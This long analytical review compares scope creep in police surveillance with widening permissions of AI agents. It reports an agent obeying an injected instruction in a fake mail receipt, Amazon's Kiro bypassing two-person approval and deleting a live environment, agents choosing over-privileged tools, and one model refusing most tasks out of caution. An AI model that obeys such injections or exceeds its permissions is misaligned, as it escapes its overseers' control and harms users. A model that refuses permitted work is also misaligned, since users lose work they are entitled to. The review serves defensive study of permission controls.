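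They also ran a small test in which the model Qwen2 7B had to read, draft, send and archive a message in a simulated mail system. After the approved message went out, the model received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outsider. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs that included the receipt. The second message went out in all nine runs under the three rules that keep permissions, and in none of the three runs with step leases. The model still completed its assigned task every time.

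This experiment clearly shows that expiring permissions can contain an agent that has already been fooled. However, it covers only one small model, one task and one trick. Because repeating the runs with different random seeds gave the same sequence of actions each time, the results are closer to one observation per rule than to a success rate.

### An agent in an engineer's place

For evidence from real deployments, Wang and colleagues searched two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for product names, the tag "agentic" and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked each candidate against its news sources and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people. Their definition of an agent includes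 chatbots.

The paper sorts the failures into 12 types, and an incident can belong to several. One type is "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions or decisions that a user delegated for one purpose gradually extend to others. It covers 44 incidents, about 6% of the total. In 28 of them, the agent took the lead instead of working with a person at every step.

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, a bug to fix. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, so it bypassed the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, which took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues take this account from press coverage. They add that it was at least the second such disruption in a few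 months, and that Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

Wang and colleagues argue that the agent took over the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's permissions. A two-person rule is useful because two people have to think about a change, but software that checks only credentials cannot detect whether the engineer thought about it. Someone evidently decided to give Kiro the bug, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone decided an agent could stand in for an engineer. Officers without access to San Francisco's plate data had obtained it in a similar way, when a partner's analysts ran searches for them.

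Withdrawing a permission may not be enough either. In another of the 44 cases, Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it could still access stored copies.

The 44 cases do not show how common the problem is. The two collections record publicly reported harm and controversy, so they leave out leftover permissions that nobody misuses. The search also missed relevant cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had not picked up and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the unchecked records would contain nearly 230 more, about a quarter of all the relevant incidents in the two collections.

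### Agents that choose the stronger tool

Excess access matters more because agents sometimes use it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on ToolPrivBench, a set of simulated office and computing tasks they built. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than the task required in over 30% of 544 scenarios. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite this finding.

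Each scenario offers the agent six tools, any of which can do the whole job. In one scenario, the agent must record that an employee has a new manager. Three tools make the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three have more power than necessary, such as the ability to write directly to the employee database. The first time the agent tries one of the ordinary tools, it gets a temporary error unrelated to permissions. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used one of the more powerful tools within five turns, before trying all the ordinary ones.

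The rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 was also below 10%, but errors affected its choices. In only 5 scenarios did it choose a powerful tool immediately, while in 13 it did so after one failure and in 35 after two failures.

The models had permission to use all six tools, so the study measures a preference, not privilege creep. But the preference makes leftover access more dangerous, because an agent that hits an error may use a permission it no longer has a reason to hold.

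A rerun makes the headline figure less certain. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October. DeepSeek-v3.2's rate fell from 31.8% to 18.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 55.9% to 12.9%. Replacing the original results with those two would change the count to 4 of 11. The differences may come from how each team ran the models and ordered the tools. Both teams also tested models that their developers have since replaced, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the newest agents.

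In another respect the original measure is too lenient, because it does not count an agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one. The powerful tool was unnecessary in these cases too, since every ordinary tool worked on the second attempt. In the rerun, Kimi K2.5 had a rate of 18% on the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87% of scenarios.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried the three ordinary tools once, then stopped and reported the failure, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the others. Because of this caution, it finished only about 20% of the tasks. Users might welcome that behavior in a payroll system but find it annoying almost anywhere else.

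Labelling each tool with its level of privilege mostly made agents wait longer before using a powerful one. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. With both, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51% of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 19%, but its overall completion rate fell from 96% to 90%.

Training agents to use only the access they need may do more. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained agent stayed within the access it needed in all 1,020 trials on kinds of tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 689 for the untrained model. The researchers had picked the most stable of three training runs, so a typical run might do somewhat worse. General safety training is no substitute, as Yang and colleagues found that teaching two models to refuse harmful requests made one slightly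 less likely to choose powerful tools and the other more likely.

### Permissions set for each task

An agent cannot misuse a permission it does not have, so most proposed remedies restrict access from outside the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that evaluations of these remedies should measure wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and delay, as well as how well they prevent attacks.

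*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures refusals directly, using 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. A fixed limit for each department first removes the permissions its staff would never need. Before the agent starts, a small language model then reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task requires. The agent gets only the permissions that pass both checks.

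Noyan weighted each permission by risk and measured how much access was removed compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted access, and adding the prediction raised this to 84.4%. Few companies would give every agent every permission, so department limits alone are a fairer baseline. The prediction removed 78% of the weighted access that remained under those limits.

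However, 23 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had required this figure to be under 10% before a system could block real work, and no version met that limit. The 84.4% also includes permissions removed by mistake, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. When a larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made the predictions on its own, only 11% of tasks lacked a needed permission. But it gave unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model at similar settings.

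An agent that lacks a permission either fails or asks a person for it. Frequent requests would bring back the kind of prompts that Claude Code's users nearly always approved, and each approval would remove part of the carefully set limit.

Noyan also tested a backup for cases in which an attacker gets round the prediction. It forbids risky combinations, such as reading uploaded files and contacting outside websites. These rules blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments when applied to everything a department may do. In the worst affected department, all 28 blocked tasks needed to contact websites but not to read uploaded files. The agents lost web access only because their department could do both. Noyan suggests enforcing the rules only when an agent tries a forbidden combination, which should avoid nearly all of these refusals, but did not test this.

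Even a perfect prediction of the permissions a task needs would leave some privilege creep, because permissions set for a whole task last until the task ends. This hardly matters in a three-step job, but an agent that works overnight could keep a permission for hours after last using it.

### Permissions that expire

GitHub can already issue some tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose going further, with an agent that starts with very few permissions and borrows others for up to 60 minutes to read something or 20 minutes to change it. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and it uses more when the permission is powerful or the agent has asked repeatedly. The agent can see how much of the budget a permission will use, and it can save some by returning the permission early.

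In their illustrative simulation, an agent repairing a build borrows read access, asks for write access six minutes later, and returns both six minutes after that. This uses 93 units of its budget, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 and kept write access open more than three times as long. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so the simulation is not evidence that real agents would borrow access this sparingly.

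The scheme would interrupt legitimate work in predictable ways. An agent still working when its loan of a permission expires has to request it again, which uses more of its budget than the first request. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions, and an attacker could drain the budget to stop legitimate work. The scheme also bars an agent that has read both private data and untrusted text from publishing anything in the same session. This rule would stop the GitHub attack, but it would also stop a programmer from using an agent to move private code into a public project, unless the owner grants an exception. Nobody has measured how often such interruptions would happen in real work. The step leases in *CreepScope* never refused a necessary action, but only because they were based on the researchers' list of what each step needed.

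Approvals, like permissions, can become outdated. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order is approved and then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, the market changes and the system cuts the agent's trading limit. Shajari's design stamps each approval with a version number and rejects the order if that number is out of date. Even an order that is still acceptable must then be approved again, and in a fast market it may miss its price. Shajari tested the design only with simulated trading.

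### A ceiling the agent cannot raise

Expiry limits how long an agent holds a permission, but not how much access it can get by asking. Some companies and security groups recommend giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) accepts this only below a fixed limit. An agent's passed tests and clean record often come from the same session that would gain the extra access, so relying on them gives the agent partial control over its own permissions. A good record also does not show that the agent can resist hidden instructions.

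In Zhang and Zhang's design, the user sets a ceiling when granting access. The agent's active permissions can shrink, or grow if the evidence supports it, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. The system limits every request to the part that falls within the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected action can then exceed what the user allowed, provided that every such action passes through a monitor, the monitor correctly identifies the action's effects, the agent cannot alter the monitor, and any helper agents are held to the same limits. Identifying effects correctly can be difficult. A monitor that classified the PocketOS token as a domain-management token, for example, would have been wrong about what the token could do.

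An agent can still do harm with permissions below its ceiling. If Kiro's ceiling had been the engineer's own access, Kiro would still have been allowed to delete the environment. Zhang and Zhang therefore add a second check, which suspends the grant when the agent or its situation changes in a way the user did not allow for. A new tool or helper agent could trigger this check, as could a move from testing code to releasing it, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

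The timing of the limit matters too. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets a limit for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the repository. Instructions hidden in the repository therefore can't influence the limit, and neither can a legitimate finding there that the repair is bigger than the user thought.

Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often their checks would interrupt people. They acknowledge that a high ceiling protects little and a low one gets in the way of useful work. A ceiling low enough to stop an agent from deleting a live environment would also stop it when deleting and rebuilding that environment is the right repair. If this happened at night, the service would stay down until someone with the authority to approve the repair woke up and did so.

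## What pushed permissions outward

Permissions most often widened because one more use of an installed system cost almost nothing, though no single cause was present in every case. Most of the larger changes also needed someone to change a default, lift a limit or pay for the equipment.

### Cheap uses and convenient defaults

Most of the expense of a camera network or a drone program comes before the first use. After that, an officer can check a family's address in seconds, and a drone already on the roof can look for debris on a road. Narrowing an AI agent's scope takes effort because someone has to remember to withdraw a permission, while leaving it in place requires no work until something goes wrong.

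Officers may not use an available tool if it takes extra steps or if they don't want the result. New Orleans police made little use of the facial recognition searches they could lawfully request, which required a form and a supervisor's approval, while the alerts that spread through the force required neither. Strom (2016), in *Research on the Impact of Technology on Policing Strategy*, describes a study of body-worn cameras in Mesa, Arizona, where use fell by 42% once the department let officers decide when to record. Recording was as easy as before, but the cameras also recorded the officers, whereas license plate readers and live facial recognition are mostly used to monitor other people.

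Defaults widen scope by applying to people who never make a choice. Flock's nationwide setting opened Mountain View's first camera without the police knowing, and Anthropic's August change switched the mode for Claude Code users who had never picked one. Vendors often benefit from wider use, which may explain why so many defaults widen scope. But a default can also narrow scope, as Flock's seven-day retention period does for new customers. Users can override strict defaults, too. Claude Code originally asked for approval for nearly everything, yet Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. In London, vendor defaults seem to have mattered little, because the Met wrote its own policy on whom to look for and where.

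### Networks, emergencies and higher authorities

A police department gains when other departments share their cameras with it, and it loses little by sharing its own. The drivers who lose privacy have no say in the settings. This helps explain why so many departments share nationwide. The incentive is not enough by itself, however. Seven European governments agreed to search one another's DNA databases, but incompatible software delayed them for years. Flock's customers all use the same system, so a department can join the national network by ticking a box.

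Emergencies give supporters of a wider scope an argument and a reason to hurry. New Orleans relaxed its ban on facial recognition in 2022, when it led the nation in murders. Three years later, supporters failed to get live alerts legalised, even after a mass killing and a jail escape within five months. The council postponed the vote several times, which gave opponents time to organise, and in the meantime a new state immigration law complicated the proposal.

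Sometimes a higher authority lifts a limit for its own reasons. The FAA considered whether Chula Vista's drones would hit other aircraft, but its waivers also exposed most of the city to police cameras. Florida authorised its wildlife officers to do immigration work, which affected drivers in any state whose police shared data with them. Permission doesn't always lead to more use, though. Chula Vista's first-responder flights fell in 2024, although the drones could go almost anywhere in the city. San Francisco doesn't fit this pattern, because state law forbade outside access throughout but a partner provided it anyway.

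### Outside money and competition

*Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) examines how federal grants changed local policing after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Two homeland security programs alone awarded more than $18 billion between 2003 and 2014. Few such programs recorded how much of their money was spent on surveillance equipment. In Seattle, council members found drones on the table at a committee meeting and learned that they had approved them two years earlier. "We didn't even know we owned drones," one of them recalled. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a center that would link all the city's surveillance systems. Crump considers some spillover into routine policing inevitable because equipment bought to stop terrorism also works on ordinary crime.

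Free equipment can avoid public review. *The Free Trial Police State*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that the police suppliers Flock and Axon often offer free trials, which tend to avoid the hearings and council votes that a purchase would require. EFF warns that residents may then have to campaign to get a pilot switched off, as they did in Denver. New Orleans received Project NOLA's alerts for free, so there was no contract that had to state their purpose.

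Money therefore does more to explain why the original scope was so vague than why it later widened. To fly farther, Chula Vista's drones needed FAA permission, which no grant could have bought. A city can also refuse the money, as New Orleans did with the federal program for high-tech policing. The ACLU's *Trump Administration Hijacks Police Grants to Leverage Local Police* (Stanley, 2026) argues that the administration uses such grants to gain influence over local forces.

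Police forces also copy one another. For *The Acquisition and Implementation of Risk Technologies by Canadian Police Services* (2024), Hill asked 15 forces how they had chosen their latest technology. Seven had informally polled other forces, five had bought a product specified by a grant or other outside funder, and only two said a vendor had approached them. The sample is very small. Vendors can also influence the informal polls. Hill and O'Connor (2024), in *Towards a Macro-Level Theoretical Understanding of Police Services' Acquisition of Risk Technologies*, cite research on contracts that give police a discount in return for testimonials and referrals.

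Competition between AI companies is harder to demonstrate. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automated reviewers for their coding agents within about a month of each other in spring 2026. The timing is consistent with rivalry, but also with pressure from users, who had been loosening the limits on both products for some time. The companies then chose different defaults. OpenAI kept the user as the reviewer unless someone changed the setting, so any competitive pressure behind Anthropic's choice of default in August did not force OpenAI to follow.

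### Trust and fatigue

Trust and fatigue both lead people to approve an agent's actions without looking at them. Someone who trusts an agent may deliberately widen its permissions, while a tired person leaves them unchanged and approves actions faster as the session goes on. Both patterns appeared with Claude Code. Experienced users ran more of their sessions without manual approval, and Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

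Neither trust in an agent's record nor fatigue explains all the evidence. If trust depended on an agent's record, people who had heard of security incidents should have been more careful, but Wu and colleagues found the opposite. Fatigue does not explain why the testers did badly even at the start, and it explains little in policing. The Met's officers see about ten alerts per deployment, too few to cause fatigue, and those who stopped Shaun Thompson questioned him even though they doubted the match. Officers searching license plates usually had no approval step that could tire them.

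### How exceptions become normal

An organisation can lower its standards without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, traced how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, their conclusion became a precedent for accepting more damage. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

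The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought managers had broken safety rules to stay on schedule. Vaughan started from the same assumption but abandoned it after finding that many of the supposed violations had complied with NASA's procedures. In the year before the accident, for example, managers repeatedly waived a restriction on launching with the faulty joints. The commission saw this as ignoring a rule, but a NASA waiver was a signed document that followed an extra engineering review.

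Besides precedent, Vaughan pointed to tight budgets and schedules, which had made compromises on safety seem normal to engineers as well as managers. NASA's structure also hid how serious the problem was, an effect she called structural secrecy. Engineers argued for a day at the lowest level of review, but their analysis took up only two pages and ten minutes at the top level. Outside safety regulators learned of a problem only if NASA's own engineers classed it as serious.

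Parts of this account fit the police cases well. The Met judges each deployment separately, and nearly every watchlist was longer than the one before. Chula Vista's shortage of officers made it tempting to send drones to minor calls. New Orleans had a clear case of structural secrecy, because its reports counted only the searches officers requested and left out automatic alerts.

But NASA's engineers did examine the O-rings after each flight. In Norfolk, nobody seems to have questioned the officer who kept entering "la la la la" as a reason for searching. Many plate searches became routine without anyone judging them acceptable, so they drew even less objection than the damaged rings had. An improper search also leaves only a log entry, with no physical damage to inspect.

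Vaughan's theory doesn't cover officers who tracked former partners, since they presumably knew it was wrong. Vaughan argues in another article, *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, that deterrence by punishment assumes people weigh the consequences and then choose to break a rule. That assumption fits those officers much better than it fits the analysts in Sacramento, who said they did not know the law.

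Research on police purchasing suggests that drift can begin as early as the purchase itself. Strom's national survey, carried out in 2014, found little connection between a department's policing strategy and the technology it bought. Purchases were often ad hoc and depended on executives' decisions, perceived needs, community demands and available funds. Hill and O'Connor compare these decisions to the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which people may acquire a solution and then look for a problem. If a department never decided what its cameras were for, it will have trouble noticing when their purpose changes.

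The connection was stronger in departments with at least 250 officers. *Strategic Policing Philosophy and the Acquisition of Technology* (Hendrix et al., 2017) found that, among these departments, those emphasising community policing or crime hotspots were more likely to use license plate readers. But planning doesn't necessarily limit growth. The Met had a detailed policy and a method for ranking hotspots, and its deployments still multiplied.

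### Did scope grow because the systems worked?

A simpler explanation is that people used these systems more because they were useful or had improved. Good evidence supports this. Among Anthropic's employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In Hill's survey, 12 of 18 respondents said their force's latest technology had performed about as expected, and the other six said it had done better. The respondents had helped to choose the technology, so they may have been generous. London's cameras also gave fewer false alerts per face as the Met used them more.

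Almost every new use, including Buford's school residency checks, is useful to someone, so usefulness alone doesn't rule out drift. Timing can help distinguish the two explanations. If performance is the main cause, scope should widen after a system improves or someone tests its benefits, and shrink when a permission stops being useful.

In Anthropic's data, the length of Claude Code's longest turns increased smoothly. It should have jumped with each release if better models were the main cause, so the smooth increase is evidence against sudden model improvements as the explanation. The agent's usefulness could still explain the increase, because users may have gradually discovered what the agent could do.

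Anthropic also concludes from these figures that its models can handle more autonomy than users permit. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Claude Code's longest turns lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measured how long the work would take a human. A 50% success rate is also a weak argument for leaving an agent unsupervised.

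The timing in London fits drift better, at least for watchlists. The watchlists had grown far beyond their announced size before the Met made the system more accurate by raising its alert threshold.

Police also bought license plate readers before there was good evidence that they reduced crime. Strom cites a randomised experiment in Mesa that found no relationship between the number of plates scanned and the rate of vehicle theft, and another study in which readers did not noticeably reduce car theft in hotspots. Both studies are at least 15 years old and don't measure how well today's national networks work. Some departments did report more arrests or more recovered cars. By 2014, 70% of large agencies were using the readers. Anthropic, by contrast, tested auto mode before making it the default, so usefulness explains that change better than it explains police adoption of plate readers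 or the broad allow-rules that users had already written.

Leftover permissions are the clearest evidence of drift. An agent that has sent its last invoice may still be able to open the accounts, even though it no longer needs to, because nobody has revoked its access. If usefulness determined scope, that access would have ended with the task.

### From police cameras to AI agents

The police cases are evidence about AI agents only by analogy. The argument has three premises:

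1. The same causes push scope outward in both settings.
2. The same kind of rules set the limits.
3. The same kind of people oversee them.

If all three hold, we should expect agents' permissions to widen in much the same way as police powers did.

The premise about causes is the strongest. In both settings, adding uses takes little effort, default settings apply to people who never chose them, and busy people take shortcuts. But the agent cases show no clear counterpart to the sharing networks or public emergencies seen in policing, and approval fatigue played little part in policing. The incentives differ too. An officer who runs an improper search risks someone else's privacy, while a programmer who skips a check often risks their own files first. This should make programmers more careful, though much less so when the agent is working on an employer's database.

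The premise about rules is weaker. Police limits are mostly written rules that the equipment often doesn't enforce, whereas an agent's limits are mostly settings that the software enforces until someone changes them, and the person they restrict can often do so. The Danish police's new use of DNA took about five years to become law, while a programmer can go from approving every command to approving none in less than a minute. Going back is just as quick, which should make expansions easier to reverse than in policing, but old allow-rules tend to survive because people forget about them. The comparison works better for companies such as Nuro, which set limits for their engineers.

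Oversight differs even more between police technology and AI agents. A police chief may have to answer to a council, a court or a reporter with a records request, while the person who authorises a coding agent is often the only one supervising it. One Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, who are only some of its users. No council could review so many separate decisions. Yet Anthropic can change the default for nearly all of its users within weeks, and no single police department can do that for the others.

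Agents can also leave much better records. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, whereas San Francisco's police couldn't tell which of the improper searches had found a plate. But the public generally has no right to see a company's logs, and Anthropic can't reliably connect separate requests into one session when customers build their own agents on its models. Judging from individual actions, it estimated that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement.

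AI agents can stop and ask their users questions, which has no counterpart in the police cases. This weakens the analogy, because an agent can raise a doubt even when nobody is watching closely. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Another 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access, and a user who grants them widens the agent's scope. Amazon's agent Kiro already had enough access to delete a live environment, so it didn't need to ask for more.

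## How often written policy constrained practice

Nobody has measured how often organisations keep to the written limits on their automated systems. The closest evidence covers a single police rule, which treats a facial recognition match as a lead and requires officers to find other evidence before arresting anyone. In the best study of this rule, between 38% and 80% of the departments that supplied arrest records had arrested people without other evidence. The range is wide because many of the records lacked enough detail to show whether officers had such evidence.

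### The rule that a match is only a lead

In the older, non-live kind of facial recognition, a detective takes a still from a surveillance video, and software searches a collection of photographs, often mug shots, for the most similar faces. If the culprit isn't in the collection, every face the software returns belongs to someone else. Many departments therefore tell officers that a match alone cannot justify an arrest.

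The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition software, 40 of which shared records of cases in which it had led to an arrest. Records from 17 of those departments had too little detail to show whether police had independent evidence, meaning anything besides the software's match, connecting the suspect to the crime. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence.

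Of the 23 departments with usable records, 15 (65%) made at least one arrest without corroborating the match. If all 17 departments with unclear records always corroborated their matches, the share would fall to 15 of 40, or 38%. If each of the 17 made at least one uncorroborated arrest, it would rise to 32 of 40, or 80%. Including the 35 departments that shared no arrest records would widen the range to between 20% and 89%. The 75 departments were not a random sample, and they are a small fraction of those that use the technology. One vendor, Clearview AI, has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools.

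An uncorroborated arrest violates department policy only if the department has a written rule requiring corroboration. The newspaper reported that the arrests contradicted internal policies "in most cases", but gave no number. If that means most of the 15 departments, at least eight (20% of the 40) broke their own rule. The newspaper also didn't report how many of the eight other departments, which made no such arrests, had a rule. Without that figure, we can't tell whether departments with the rule corroborated matches more often than departments without it.

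The study could overstate how often police made arrests on a match alone, because an officer may have corroborated a match without writing it down. Some departments denied making such arrests, though they gave no documents to support this. The study could also understate the number, because departments that keep detailed records and hand them over are probably more careful than those that do neither.

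The study counts departments rather than arrests, so a department that had made forty uncorroborated arrests would count the same as Florence, Kentucky, where police made four. An uncorroborated arrest is also not necessarily wrongful, since one of the four people in Florence pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use their judgment.

In a federal lawsuit over his 2024 arrest in Florence for check fraud, Alain Vizcay Osorio says that the department's policy treats face recognition matches only as leads, but that a detective arrested him without properly verifying his identity. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. In November 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's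 *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). If other courts agree, this limit will apply even to departments that have not put it in their written policies.

### Christopher Gatlin's sixteen months in jail

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform outside St. Louis, leaving him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. A transit police detective studied grainy video and asked at homeless shelters, without success. Months later, he uploaded a still from the video to a program that searches more than 250,000 local mug shots. The program's manual calls for a high-quality image, but the man in the still wore a hood and a surgical mask that hid part of his face. The city's policy describes the results as "nonscientific" and warns that they "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision".

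The program returned several names. The detective built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no history of violent offenses and no apparent link to the station. In August 2021, police showed the guard photographs of six men. He told them he remembered very little, put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man. When he wavered, a second detective encouraged him to imagine the two men in a stocking cap. The guard then chose Gatlin, and the detective had him circle the photo.

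Police had no other evidence when they filed a complaint against Gatlin, who could not pay the $75,000 bond. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Months after the arrest, an officer mentioned in a deposition that he had recorded the guard's identification on a body camera. A judge watched the recording in February 2024 and immediately excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped all charges the following month. When Gatlin's lawyer questioned him in court, the detective said these steps were not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

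The detective could argue that the match was not his sole basis for the arrest, because he also had a witness. But the software had picked Gatlin for his resemblance to the man in the video, so even a witness with a good memory might have chosen him. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an ACLU article by Yu and Wessler, counts at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups tainted in this way. An officer's own comparison of the two faces also adds little evidence. A trained examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidate photos, and Detroit police wrongfully arrested him partly because of her finding.

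Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar protection in state law. These rules are better than St. Louis's because they specify what does not count as corroboration. Police can also do more to corroborate a match than St. Louis did. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators who used facial recognition also gathered phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation has produced more than 1,200 convictions.

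In January 2025, The Washington Post reported eight known wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler list 14, several of them more recent. They omit Osorio and Jason Vernau, a Miami man whom the software had identified correctly. Vernau had cashed a legitimate check at a bank on the day of a fraud there, and the bank's investigator sent police the wrong clip. Checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him, so corroboration protects people from human mistakes as well as false matches.

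Adding both men brings the total to 16, but the true number could be much higher. At the time of the newspaper's study, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure when police use the software. The list also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed correct matches.

### Duties that nobody carried out

Official audits cover fewer agencies but can examine their internal practices. California's plate reader law, SB 34, requires agencies to publish a detailed policy and audit their systems periodically. The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) examined the police in Fresno and Los Angeles and the sheriff's offices in Marin and Sacramento counties. The Los Angeles police had no policy, and the other three agencies' policies left out some of what the law required.

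None of the four agencies had audited its users' searches, although Fresno's and Sacramento's own policies required it. In Fresno, the official who ran the system thought another division did the audits, and the sergeant responsible for them did not know this was part of the job until the state auditor asked. In Sacramento, an officer said her predecessor had never told her that audits were necessary.

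In the auditor's statewide survey, 96% of the departments with plate readers reported having a policy, but the four audits suggest that having a policy is a poor guide to what a department did. Sacramento did not require users to enter a case number or a reason for a search. Users left both blank in 66% of searches, so an auditor could have checked at most about a third of them.

The agencies followed a limit more reliably when software enforced it. Fresno, Marin and Sacramento had set their systems to delete plate images at the end of the retention period. But the software did not delete old lists of wanted or suspicious vehicles, and administrators in Marin and Sacramento didn't know they had to delete them manually. Sacramento had kept several lists for as long as six years, although its limit for images was two years.

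Some departments have since made changes. Los Angeles issued an order on plate readers in December 2020, and the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 24 Responses* cites its provisions on audits. Fresno completed its first audit in June 2021, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses*. But in 2023 civil liberties groups found 71 agencies in breach of the same law. That number equals about three in ten of the 230 departments with plate readers in the auditor's survey, though the share would be smaller if more departments had bought readers by then.

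### Missing rules and vague ones

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied seven law enforcement agencies that used outside facial recognition services between 2019 and 2022. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) reports that all seven started without requiring any training in the technology. Six of them ran about 60,000 searches in that period without a training requirement, so none of those searches counts as a violation of one.

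FBI officials had told colleagues responsible for privacy and ethics that certain staff had to take training to use one service, but the bureau only recommended the training. Of the 196 employees who had used the service, 10 had completed facial recognition training.

Agencies have since carried out seven of GAO's ten recommendations. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023, and in 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement set up a process to ensure that only trained investigators can get a Clearview account. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire. The other three recommendations, about privacy requirements, were still open at GAO's last update. Training may also matter in court. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) describes a wrongful arrest case in Nevada in which the police department's liability depends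 on how it trained its officers.

In New York City, the inspector general for the police could not tell whether officers followed the rules on surveillance technology. A 2020 law, the POST Act, required the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish policies for its surveillance technologies and the inspector general to audit compliance every year. The NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022) found most of the 36 policies so generic that a meaningful audit was impracticable. Under the plate reader policy, for example, users received "command level training," which the policy did not describe. The policy also let the department share data with unnamed outside agencies, so an officer could not violate it by choosing the wrong one.

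None of the complaints the inspector general received alleged a breach of these policies. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, since few people could have recognised a breach. A vague rule is also rarely violated, even when officers do things its drafters would have disliked.

When an NYPD rule was specific, outsiders found apparent breaches. The department's facial recognition policy forbids searches of photographs outside its own collection unless one of three senior officials approves. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a complaint from public defenders, describes a case in which the authorised unit found no match, but an intelligence unit supplied one a few hours later. Police then arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. The defenders did not know which photographs the second unit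 had searched or whether anyone had approved the search, so they could not prove that the unit had broken the rule.

Officers can also follow a precise rule while defeating its purpose. The same complaint describes a fire marshal who ran a facial recognition search for a police detective. A judge said the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not". The Washington Post found that police in Austin and San Francisco, where local bans applied, had repeatedly asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. As in New Orleans, whether these requests broke the bans depends on how the bans define "use".

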